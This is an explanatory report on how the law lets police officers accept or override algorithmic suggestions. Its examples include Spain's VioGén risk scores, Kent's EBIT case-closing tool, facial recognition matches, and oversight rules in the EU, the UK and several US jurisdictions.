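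Even in 2014, the figure could not show why officers kept the level. Some may have considered it carefully and agreed, while others may have accepted it without much thought. Some may have thought it too high but had no power to lower it, and officers whose cases were already at "extreme" could not raise it. To detect blind reliance, a researcher would need to find cases in which the officer knew something important that the form had missed, and count how often the officer raised the level.

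A rate of 5% is also not obviously too low. Police had made more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025. If officers had raised the level at the 2014 rate throughout, they would have done so about 350,000 times.

Since 2015, Spanish law has required governing bodies and auditing for fully automated decisions by public authorities. The rule does not cover VioGén because an officer takes part, but Eticas cites the 95% figure to question how much the officer contributes. The figure is a good reason to audit the system, whatever the officers were thinking, because they will usually leave a wrong level unchanged.

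More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed for its audit reported problems with the questionnaire, and many people who have just reported an assault are too shocked to answer clearly. Even an officer who considers the risk level conscientiously can keep a wrong one because the answers were wrong. Only 35% of the women knew their risk level, whereas the 2025 rules require officers to tell each woman hers. Since Eticas had no access to the ministry's data and worked with a campaigning group, its interviewees may not be typical. The lack of data also weakens its claim that the system gives out only as many "extreme" ratings as the police can afford.

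### Deaths after a low score

AlgorithmWatch reports that in February 2018 a psychologist named Itziar P. went to the police in Castellón with recordings of her husband's threats, including one that they would all end up dead and he would end up in jail. An officer entered her answers into VioGén, which rated the risk low. A judge refused her request to stop her husband's visits to their two young daughters, partly because of that rating. Seven months later the husband killed both girls and jumped from a window. According to her lawyer, the forms at that time did not properly cover the danger to children.

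The officer had the power to raise the level. The case also shows that a score can influence people who never saw the interview, since Spanish police send the score to the judge and prosecutor with the file.

Counts of such deaths are alarming but hard to interpret. Of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their aggressor, 14 had a rating of "low" or "no apreciado". AlgorithmWatch traces the figure to a leaked document from Spain's judicial council, while the AI Incident Database credits a report by the Observatory on Domestic and Gender Violence. Most women who go to the police receive a low rating, so most deaths would fall in that group even if the ratings had no predictive value. Eticas calculates that one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 received it. If the proportion was similar in 2014, chance would put about 13 of the 15 deaths among women without a protective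 rating. The same pattern would appear if the ratings were accurate and police protection had saved the women rated at higher risk.

For the longer period from 2003 to 2021, Eticas gives a count of 71 murdered women who had reported to the police but never received a risk level that brings protection. VioGén began in July 2007, so some of them may never have had a score.

Neither count can measure the tool's accuracy. But the 2014 figure shows that the override did not help 14 women, because no officer had raised their cases to medium or above and kept them there.

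### The ministry's own tests

López Ossorio and his team tested the formula in a 2017 study. AlgorithmWatch reports an "area under the curve" of between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that a randomly chosen woman whose aggressor attacked again has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman whose aggressor did not. A coin toss would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. At 0.658, the formula puts about a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

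That is useful, but it leaves several questions open. The people who built the tool also tested it, and Eticas complains that this is true of most studies of VioGén. They tested it on new assaults, not killings, which are so rare that López Ossorio puts the chance of one after a report at about one in ten thousand. A tool can also rank women well by risk and still label too many of them "low" if the cutoff for the next level is too high. The test also doesn't show whether officers improve on the formula. To find out, the ministry would have to check whether the women whose level officers raised were in more danger than other women with the same computed level.

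The ministry changed the form in March 2019, after the murders in Castellón. The new version ran a second calculation for lethal violence, which could raise the risk level automatically, and it flagged children at risk. According to López Ossorio, the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. Raising levels automatically was probably a more dependable correction than relying on officers to override them one by one, although the increase does not show that the right women were rated high-risk.

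### More room in the Basque Country

The Basque police, the Ertzaintza, use EPV-R, a 20-question scale with a maximum of 48 points. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that officers must ask at least 12 of the questions, including six of those that predict violence best. A score above 24 means severe risk, above 18 high and above 10 medium.

Officers cannot lower the result here either, but they have more discretion in how they answer the questions. For example, they rate the man's jealousy from zero to three points. They also decide whether the man or the woman comes from a culture "other than the Western one", apparently without any list of countries. Two officers could interview the same woman, both follow the rules, and reach different totals. The score that reaches the court therefore includes the officer's opinion. Julián García, a former examining judge, told AlgorithmWatch that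 he received these scores with little explanation of how the police had reached them.

García remembered a man who watched his partner's home from a bench and rang her bell at night, until she and her daughter needed mental health treatment. The scale rated the risk low because its questions give heavy weight to weapons and physical violence. García considered the risk high and granted a protection order. A preliminary 2022 study he contributed to found that the scale rated 53% of high-risk cases as low when the cutoff for severe risk was ten points. Police could catch more of these cases by lowering the cutoff, but this would also cause more false alarms.

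Oskar Fernandez, the Ertzaintza chief inspector who developed the computer platform around the scale, said that officers normally raise the result. That would contrast sharply with Spain's 95%, but the force does not count how often they do it. He also said that nobody under the force's protection had been murdered since 2011. Men killed 20 women in the Basque Country between 2011 and 2020, but the public statistics do not record which of them had police protection. These figures therefore cannot show whether greater freedom made Basque officers better judges of danger than officers elsewhere in Spain.

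### Closing cases in Kent

Kent Police introduced the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, or EBIT, across the force in January 2018. Control room staff used it for minor assaults and public order offences, but not for domestic abuse, hate crime or more serious assaults. McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues (2020) explain how it worked in *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)*. Pughsley was Kent's chief constable, and two of his three co-authors were also serving officers in the force.

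The tool uses eight facts available at the end of the first inquiries. Each adds a fixed amount to a total that starts at −6.758. A named suspect adds 3.464, a victim who supports prosecution adds 2.387, and a report within 28 days adds 1.606. A case with only those three facts totals 0.699, which the formula e^x / (1 + e^x) converts to a score of 0.67 on a scale from zero to one. Cases scoring above 0.5 went to an investigator automatically. If the victim still supported prosecution and reported within 28 days, but could offer a cooperative witness and camera footage instead of a suspect's name, the score would be 0.15.

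When a case scored below 0.5, staff answered a second set of questions about the public interest, such as whether the suspect had harmed the victim before or was on bail. Certain answers sent the case to a supervisor, who could order an investigation despite the low score, refer the victim to another service or close the file. Otherwise the software recommended closing the case unless new evidence appeared. Staff never saw the score, so a low number could not sway them, but they also could not tell whether a case had fallen just below 0.5 or far below it. Like the Spanish officer, the supervisor could override the score to do more for the victim.

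McFadzien and colleagues tried the tool on 931 past cases and reported a false-negative rate of about 3%, which they calculated by dividing the 26 solved cases the tool would have dropped by all 931. Police had solved only 139 of those cases, so the tool would have dropped 19% of the solved cases. A victim would probably care more about the 19% figure.

In the first six months of live use, staff ran 7,947 cases through the tool. It sent 3,427 to investigators, who solved 175. The remaining cases could not fairly test the tool, because police rarely solve a case after closing it, so a wrong recommendation to close would look right.

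Kent dealt with this by investigating a random selection of cases regardless of what the tool recommended. *Hold them or fold them*, a 2021 study that Kent Police supported financially, reports the results for 788 of them. Police solved three of the 428 cases the tool would have closed and 19 of the 360 it recommended investigating. The cases it recommended were therefore about seven times as likely to be solved, which is good evidence that the tool sorts these offences usefully.

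The tool would have dropped three of the 22 solved cases, or 14%, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The comparison also holds only if investigators worked as hard on the cases the tool would have closed as on the others.

Gibbons reports in *Global progressive policing* that other forces, including Dyfed-Powys Police in Wales, have taken up the idea. Kent's results for minor assaults provide little evidence about burglary, which would need its own model. If such a model also gave a large weight to having a named suspect, and a force counted Hale's name from the face search, an uncorroborated match would make the burglary look more solvable even if Hale was not involved.

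Spanish police have the opposite gap in their knowledge. Women with low scores receive little protection, so police can see whether men attack them. Police cannot know whether a woman at the extreme level would have been attacked without a guard, and it would be unethical to withdraw protection at random to find out.

### What the one-way rule buys

A one-way override lets officers raise a score but not lower it. An officer who doubts the woman's story, knows the accused man socially or wants to go home cannot change "high" to "low". This is valuable in domestic violence cases, where victims often play down the danger themselves. The ministry warns officers that victims may excuse the aggressor or blame themselves.

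Tying officers to the score keeps some false alarms in place until the next assessment. An officer who knows a harmless explanation for the answers that produced a high score must still provide the patrols, which leaves fewer hours for protecting other women. Meanwhile, the man must live with closer police attention. The Spanish rules make exceptions when the facts are clear. For example, officers can suspend active monitoring at any risk level if the man is in prison and cannot physically reach the woman.

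The ban on lowering the computed level also applies only to the final step. An officer who disbelieves the woman can still answer "no" or "not known" on the form, and the software will compute a lower level from those answers. Once a case is rated low and no court order is in force, the officer's judgement also plays a large part in whether it remains active.

Most importantly, under the one-way rule, a score that is too low stays too low unless an officer notices and acts. This was the error in Itziar P.'s case. Legislators could require a second opinion on low scores when certain warning signs are present, as Kent did with its supervisor. They could also make the officer write down why a low score seems right, which is close to what Eticas recommends.

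A one-way rule for face searches would have to work in the opposite direction, because a stronger match makes Hale more likely to be jailed. The detective could treat the match as weaker than the software rates it, but never as stronger.

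## When is an officer forbidden to act on an AI suggestion alone?

The EU, the UK, Maryland and Detroit all forbid police to act on some AI suggestions alone, but "alone" means different things in these rules. EU and UK data protection law bans certain decisions in which no person really took part. Maryland and Detroit forbid arrests when the police have no evidence besides a facial recognition match. A detective who compares Hale's photograph with the footage, agrees with the software and arrests him without other evidence would probably not break the European ban, but she would break Detroit's.

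### What a match is worth

A match needs other evidence because a search of a large database can return far more false matches than correct ones. Suppose the detective searches one million photographs, each of a different person, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in every 100,000. She should expect ten false matches. If there is a 50% chance that the burglar is in the database, and the software finds him 90% of the time when he is, the search returns an average of 0.45 correct matches (0.5 × 0.9). Any one match then has about a 4% chance of being the burglar (0.45 ÷ 10.45).

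That justifies a call to Hale's employer, but hardly justifies holding Hale overnight. The figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If the same software searched 19 million photographs, the size of the UK police collection, it would return about 190 false matches, and the 4% chance would fall to about 0.2% if nothing else changed. A stricter setting would remove many false matches but miss more burglars. The software also makes more mistakes with some groups, so the same match can be weaker evidence against a black man than against a white one. Hale's place at the top of the list should raise his 4% somewhat, but the detective cannot work out by how much from his 91% score.

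Now suppose phone records put Hale's phone near the burgled house, 100 miles from his home, at the time of the burglary. Suppose also that this is 100 times more likely if he is the burglar than if he is not. Before the detective saw the records, the odds that the match was right were 0.45 to 10. Multiplying the first number by 100 makes the odds 45 to 10, a chance of about 82%. She now has a strong suspicion, although nearly one in five people arrested on evidence like this would be innocent.

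### Why a line-up adds little

After a match, police often show a witness a photo line-up, which mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of people who are not suspects. Suppose the householder saw the burglar and would pick him out 80% of the time. If Hale were innocent and the police suspected him for reasons unrelated to his looks, she might pick him 8% of the time. She would then be ten times as likely to pick Hale if he were guilty, so her picking him would raise the 4% chance of his guilt to about 31%.

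But the software selected Hale because he looks like the burglar, so the witness might pick him 40% of the time even if he were innocent. She would then be only twice as likely to pick him if he were guilty, so her choice would raise the probability of his guilt from 4% to about 8%, however well the police ran the line-up.

The first widely known wrongful arrest after a face search in the United States followed this pattern. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A search had matched a still from the shop's camera with his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor then picked him out of a photo line-up. She had seen the thief only on video, so she was in effect repeating the software's comparison. The city later paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

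### The European ban and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive governs how police handle personal data. Article 11 (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, 2016) requires each member state to ban decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. An arrest has an adverse legal effect, and close surveillance might significantly affect someone even without changing their legal rights. If the decision uses biometric data, such as a facial template, the state must also have suitable measures in place to protect the person.

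National or EU law can lift the ban by authorising the automated decision, provided that the law also gives the person safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. The ban also has a gap, because if a detective has to click "approve" before an arrest, the police can say that the decision was not solely automated.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed a similar gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused an applicant a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which, like Article 11, covers decisions based solely on automated processing (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). SCHUFA had only calculated the score, and the lender had decided to refuse the loan.

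The court nevertheless held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so if the law treated the score as mere preparation, companies could get round the ban and leave applicants without protection. According to Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, the court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability.

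The GDPR does not cover police investigations, so the ruling does not directly settle what Article 11 means. But the GDPR's wording is so close to Article 11's that a suspect's lawyer would cite the ruling. Suppose a central police unit runs face searches and sends each match to local detectives, who almost always arrest the person matched. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the match would be the decision, no matter who signed the paperwork. The match would not count as the decision if the detectives usually investigated first and often dropped the candidate.

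The ruling also makes the 95% figure from VioGén more awkward for Spain. A court assessing how strongly officers drew on the score would want to know how often they changed it. Spain could answer that officers gather and check the facts behind the score, which no lender did for SCHUFA. A high acceptance rate can also mean that a tool is accurate, so the SCHUFA test can apply to an accurate system as easily as to a poor one.

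### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the output of a biometric identification system. Article 5(3) applies this ban to live systems in public places, and Article 26(10) applies it to searches after the event, such as the detective's search for the burglar. Neither article lets national law authorise an exception. Both are narrower than the Directive in that they do not mention decisions that significantly affect someone without having a legal effect.

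The Act also requires police to get permission for many of these searches. They generally need it before using a live system, although in urgent cases they can apply within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. For later searches, the European Commission's *Article 26* gives them up to 48 hours to apply to a judge or an administrative authority. They need no permission for a first attempt to identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The detective's search would probably fall within this exception, but she still could not arrest Hale on the result alone.

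Article 26(10) does not yet apply, so she could neither rely on it nor break it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Until then, the national laws that implement the Directive are the main EU safeguard for someone in Hale's position.

For live systems, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the Commission's guidelines interpret the ban. The guidelines give arrest on an identification "without further checks" as an example of what it forbids, and say that two competent people must separately confirm the match before police act on it. A second reviewer will catch some bad matches, but a close lookalike may well get past both people. If the police have nothing besides the match and two people who agree with it, the Act's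 wording allows a defence lawyer to argue that an arrest still rests solely on the output.

### Sensitive data and delayed review in the UK

Britain used to ban significant police decisions made without human involvement, unless a law required or authorised them. New sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* replaced that ban and came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no *meaningful human involvement*. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. A quick click on "approve" may therefore not count as meaningful, though the Act sets no minimum time or effort.

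The new ban applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometric data that identifies someone, and the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises the decision can lift it. The ban covers a face match with Hale, but would generally not cover a score that used his age, postcode and past arrests to predict whether he would reoffend. A force could let such a score alone decide whether he got a place on a rehabilitation programme, but it would have to tell him about the decision and let him respond to it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

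Investigators can delay even these safeguards if applying them would prejudice an investigation. A person must instead reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", and that person's involvement must be meaningful. The section sets no deadline in days, so a program could mark Hale for extra monitoring without anyone reviewing the decision until the inquiry no longer needed secrecy.

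The delay matters less for arrests, because the rule in *O'Hara* still requires the arresting officer to personally suspect the person being arrested. With Parliament's approval, a minister can change what the ban covers by making regulations that define which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. These could rule out quick sign-offs or allow them.

### Maryland's requirement of other evidence

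American rules of this kind concern proof. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182*, in effect since October 2024, a facial recognition match may not be the "sole basis" for probable cause or for identifying someone, and police need "additional, independently obtained evidence". A trained person must also verify every match before police use it in an investigation. Since the law requires this check as well as additional evidence, an officer's agreement that the faces look alike can hardly count as that evidence.

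The law is less clear about how strong that evidence must be. It refers to additional evidence "establishing probable cause or a positive identification". Read literally, this means the other evidence must establish one of these without the match. Hale's phone records might fail that test, because many innocent people's phones were probably near the house that evening. On a looser reading, the police could add the records to the match, which is how the chance reached 82% in the example. The literal reading protects suspects better, but it lets the police use the match only to find other evidence.

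Maryland also left open whether a line-up counts as independent evidence. Government Technology's *Safeguards Absent in Maryland Facial Recognition Policy* reports that the ACLU of Maryland asked the state police to say, in their model policy for local forces, that a line-up built on a face match does not count, but the published policy did not say so. Montgomery County's police went a little further by requiring officers to use a different photograph of the suspect in the line-up from the one the software matched. That would not help Hale much if he were innocent, because he would probably resemble the burglar in the other photograph too.

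### Detroit's settlement

Under the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, on a face match and a line-up identification alone. They need further independent and reliable evidence, and the form they fill in gives a DNA match, a fingerprint, call records and witness statements as examples. The terms are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The department's rules also require probable cause to come from methods other than facial recognition, which is close to the literal reading of Maryland's law.

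Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must also confirm that reliable evidence besides the match points to the suspect. Officers may not use any image from the face search in the line-up, and the officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect. Only someone who saw the offender in person may be the witness, a rule that would have excluded the security contractor in Robert Williams's case.

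Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match before a detective receives it, and two senior officers must agree in writing before an arrest. The detective's report includes a warning that any result "will always be false" if the offender has no photograph in the database. This is why the burglary example includes an even chance that the burglar's photograph is missing from the database.

These rules will let some guilty people go. If the householder saw the burglar clearly but the police have only her memory and the match, they cannot show her Hale's picture. Detroit limits both the harm and the benefit by allowing face searches only for certain violent crimes and for home invasions in which the intruder is armed or someone else is at home. A detective there could not have run the search that matched Hale if the house was empty and the burglar unarmed. The city agreed not to weaken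 the new protections for four years, until June 2028, and the court can enforce the agreement until then.

### How Virginia's bill lost its ban

In 2025, Virginia considered a ban on relying solely on AI recommendations but ended up with something much weaker. As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) would have required a qualified person to review and approve an AI recommendation before anyone used it in a criminal justice decision. It would also have barred decisions on bail, sentencing, probation or parole based solely on an AI recommendation without documented oversight. The record would have had to include the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting the recommendation.

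A Virginia House committee rewrote the bill within two weeks. Under the new version, an AI recommendation "shall not be the sole basis" for a decision, and a human had to make the final one. The committee dropped the duty to record reasons. The new definition of criminal justice decisions covered prosecution and prison supervision but did not mention police investigations.

The final law dropped the words "sole basis" as well. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible person to make the decision, and forbids making it "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". A probation officer who adopted every score she saw would comply. Under the committee's version, a lawyer could at least have argued that the score was the sole basis for her decision.

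Virginia's law lists decisions from pre-trial detention to rehabilitation, but not stops, searches or arrests. It would therefore not help Hale until a prosecutor or judge dealt with his case. It does preserve his right to raise any objection to the use of an AI recommendation that other law allows.

### Live alerts

During a trial of live facial recognition in Western Australia that ended on 31 October 2026, an alert was "not, by itself, grounds to arrest or exercise powers", according to Western Australia Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. This rule is a police policy, not a statute. It covers more than Maryland's ban because officers also exercise a power when they stop or search someone.

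The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, of which the force counted nine as incorrect. The force reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the share of all scanned faces that produced an incorrect alert. A person stopped because of an alert would care more about the share of alerts that were wrong, which was 3%, compared with about 96% of returned matches in the burglary example. The force says it used a conservative threshold, which would have kept false alerts down.

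Even an alert that is 97% likely to be right is worth checking, because the officer is standing in front of the person and can easily ask for identification. The police should also already have grounds for any arrest, such as an outstanding warrant, so the software only has to find the right person. Many alerts did not call for an arrest. During the trial, officers made 122 arrests and also identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders.

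The check can still go wrong if officers trust the alert too much. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that in February 2024 a Metropolitan Police system confused Shaun Thompson with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Under Western Australia's rule, the alert alone would not have justified that threat.

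### Testing the bans on real arrests

The bans differ on whether the detective may arrest Hale when she has a match with him and one other thing. The table shows the result under each ban, assuming the search was lawful. She would also have to meet the ordinary legal requirements for arrest.

| Ban | She compares the faces and agrees | The householder picks Hale from a line-up | Phone records put Hale near the house |
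| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Directive, Article 11 | Yes, unless she merely approves the match | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26(10), from December 2027 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| UK, section 50B | Yes, if her involvement is meaningful | Yes | Yes |
| Maryland | No | Unclear | Yes, on the looser reading |
| Detroit | No | No | Probably, with written approval from two senior officers |

Alvi Choudhury's arrest is an example of the first situation, because the police said their officers relied on their own visual assessment after the match. The new British sections were not yet fully in force in January 2026, but even if they had been, they would probably not have helped him, because a court would likely treat that assessment as meaningful human involvement. A Maryland or Detroit rule would have prevented the arrest if the match and the assessment were the only evidence the police had.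 According to Biometric Update, the force has since acknowledged to Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology may have led to his arrest, and he is claiming damages from both forces involved.

Kimberlee Williams's case shows that a ban on acting on a face match alone has to cover warrants as well as arrests. Oklahoma police arrested her in 2021 on a Maryland warrant after a face search wrongly linked her to a bank fraud. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland, yet she spent six months in jail before the charges were dropped, according to Eurasia Review. Because the Oklahoma officers had a warrant, a ban on arrests based on a match alone would probably not have stopped them. It would have had to stop the Maryland police from requesting the warrant, or the judge from granting it.

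Maryland passed its law three years too late to help her. Today it would probably prevent the facial recognition search, because police may use the technology only for listed crimes such as violence, trafficking and stalking, and bank fraud is not listed. If the police searched anyway, they would need independent evidence against her, and her lawyers say she had never been in the state.

In April 2026 the ACLU counted Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth person on its tally of wrongful arrests after false face matches. Three of those arrests were in Detroit, and all three people were Black, according to the ACLU of Michigan. We can't tell from the tally how often face searches go wrong, because many mistakes never become public and nobody has a reliable national count of searches. Police officers carried out these arrests, so a rule that only required a person to be involved would probably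 have prevented few of them, while one that required independent evidence might have prevented many more.

It would have done so only if officers had obeyed it. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after face matches, without independent evidence and in most cases against their own policies.

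## What must the law provide for an officer to be free to reject a suggestion?

English law already lets the detective decline to arrest Hale, because under *O'Hara* she must personally suspect him to arrest him. But she has little practical freedom to decline if she has two minutes to study the candidate list, or if her sergeant counts every rejected match as a missed arrest. The law would also have to give her time, information and protection, and ensure that her rejection reaches colleagues who might still act on the match. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on some of these requirements, but they do not apply yet.

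### The power to override in the AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, including the software that searches for Hale's face. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies the system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation.

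The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires the provider to supply the system in a way that helps people stay aware of it. A line of text beside the candidate list might be enough to comply, but a detective who sees the same line on every search may soon stop reading it.

The provider can build a safeguard into the software, such as a screen that withholds Hale's name until the detective has marked the differences between the two faces. It can also describe a safeguard in its instructions and leave the police force, which the Act calls the deployer, to carry it out. This second option is cheaper for the provider. A force that develops its own tool is both provider and deployer.

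Article 26 requires the force to follow the provider's instructions. Article 26(2) also requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. The article does not define these terms and leaves the force free to organise its own resources. If the instructions called for 20 minutes on each candidate list, a force that allowed two minutes would probably breach the Act. If they did not mention time, the detective's lawyer would have to argue that time is part of "necessary support". Companies that sell software to the police have little reason to write demanding instructions.

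The provider and the force owe these duties, but neither article gives the detective a personal right to reject a match. If her force punished her for doing so, she could complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, as anyone can under Article 85. EU whistleblower law would protect her for reporting a breach, but not for rejecting Hale. Her best argument would be that an officer who can be punished for overriding the software lacks the "authority" that Article 26(2) requires. No court has ruled on this.

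The Act's list of high-risk uses includes predictions that a particular person will offend or become a victim. It does not clearly include a score like Kent's, which concerned a case, not a person. It is harder to say whether the Act covers Spain's VioGén. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce an output (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and Spain could argue that VioGén only adds up weighted answers. If the Act did apply, the ban on lowering a VioGén score would seem to conflict with the power to "reverse" an output. But Article 14 requires that power only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Spain could argue that a one-way override is appropriate because it protects women.

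Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the application of both articles from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Padella (2026) argues in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* that this change has already weakened the Act. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply, unless the design changed significantly, so these duties may take even longer to apply to some police software.

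### Two people must agree, unless the law excuses the police

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The force may take "no action or decision" on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Read literally, this would stop the detective from acting on the match, even by telephoning Hale's employer, until a colleague had also confirmed it. Either of them could stop the inquiry by disagreeing.

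The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, allow both people to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator (Mishcon de Reya reproduces the passage). The detective could therefore run the search, confirm the match and hand it to her own sergeant. The word "separately" suggests that the sergeant should examine the faces without knowing what she concluded, but the article does not explicitly require it. A sergeant who knows she has confirmed the match may be less likely to reject it.

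The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A national parliament can therefore exempt its police from the second check, and the article does not require a replacement. The exception makes most sense for live alerts, which officers must act on quickly, although someone in the camera van can often look at the same two images. There is little reason for it in the burglary case, where the detective has days to find a second person.

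### What an officer needs in practice

Checking an AI suggestion takes time. If a facial recognition search returns 20 photographs and a careful comparison takes three minutes each, checking one list takes an hour. A force that runs 30 such searches a week needs most of one officer's working week to check them. If the force allows ten minutes a list, the officer will look at the first few faces and stop. A statute could forbid anyone to act on a match until the check is complete, but officers would then have less time for other investigations.

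The detective also needs to know how uncertain the match is, which she cannot learn from Hale's 91% score. She needs the number of photographs searched and the rate of false matches at the setting used, including for people of Hale's sex and ethnicity. The provider can supply the error rates, but only the force knows how many photographs it holds and how blurred the burglar's image was. She should also see the other scores, because Hale's first place means very little if the second man on the list scored 90%.

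The rank needed to approve or reject a suggestion matters because officers will tend to choose the step that needs fewer signatures. Detroit requires two senior officers to approve an arrest that began with a face match. If it instead required their approval to reject a match, a busy detective would have a reason to accept a doubtful one. A good rule would let the most junior person who examines Hale's match reject it, but require a senior officer's approval to act on it. For a warning that a woman is in danger, officers should need a senior officer's approval to take no action.

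In England and Wales, the detective must also follow force policies and lawful orders under the Police (Conduct) Regulations 2020. She could refuse to arrest Hale if she did not suspect him, but if a policy or order required her to spend the afternoon checking where he was, she would have to do it, even if she doubted the match.

Lawmakers have done least to protect officers from discipline for rejecting a suggestion. *Hough* gives a good defence to an officer who relies on a computer entry, but an officer who rejects a correct match has no protection as clear. If the detective lets Hale go and he burgles another house, anyone reviewing the file will see that the software named him, whereas if she arrests the wrong man, she can blame the software. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, people who work on AI governance say that oversight depends on the overseer having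 enough "AI literacy, training and authority". Training will not help much if a force treats each rejection as a failure, and Articles 14 and 26 do not mention discipline or performance targets.

A statute could require police forces to judge decisions to accept or reject a suggestion by what the officer knew at the time, and forbid targets for the share of suggestions that officers accept. It should not protect a detective who rejected a match because the person it identified is her cousin.

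Officers are under more pressure to follow a suggestion when someone's life may be at risk. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can breach the right to life if police knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. A high risk score in the file would help a bereaved family show that the police ought to have known. An officer who rejects such a warning therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who follows it and makes an unnecessary visit.

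### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Officers can also act on a suggestion after someone else has correctly rejected it. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that looks for guns in images from more than 7,000 cameras. On 20 October 2025 it raised an alert at Kenwood High School. This was an emergency, not an investigation, but the police still had to respond to a computer's suggestion. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of the events.

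Software mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, The Baltimore Banner reported, and issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 the school system's safety director, a safety manager and a member of the county police department had reviewed and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police handcuffed the student at gunpoint, according to the Baltimore newspaper AFRO (2025).

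The three reviewers had the authority to override the software and used it correctly within two minutes. The principal was among the staff who receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", but the official timeline does not explain why the report to the school's officer came 11 minutes after the cancellation. One reviewer worked with the police department, but officers still came looking for someone with a weapon.

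The school system promised reminders in its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns to the safety director. The police department promised to remind school officers of its after-hours procedures. These steps depend on people remembering the right procedure when they think there is a gun in a school. It would be safer if a cancellation replaced the alert on every screen that had shown it. A dispatcher who hears about a computer alert second-hand could also take a few seconds to ask whether anyone has reviewed it.

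Face matches need the same treatment because they last much longer than gun alerts. If the detective rules Hale out but leaves the candidate list in the file, a colleague who takes over the burglary case may find his name and start again. West Fargo police declined to seek charges against Angela Lipps, but police in neighbouring Fargo still obtained a warrant. If a rule had attached West Fargo's rejection to the match, the Fargo detective would have seen it, and so would the judge if the detective had to disclose it.

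### Courts that wanted less discretion

The main British cases on police facial recognition concern the opposite complaint, that officers have too much freedom. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after the force used live facial recognition near him on a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that the force's policies left too much to individual officers because they did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. One watchlist category covered people "where intelligence is required", which could have meant almost anyone.

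South Wales Police also pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The judges said this did not answer the claim that the force had failed to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. They observed that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces. A force must therefore test its software even if its officers are free to reject the results.

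The Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed policy in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, whom the force's cameras had confused with his brother, challenged the policy with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy limits live cameras to crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. The policy also sets detailed criteria for watchlists and requires senior approval.

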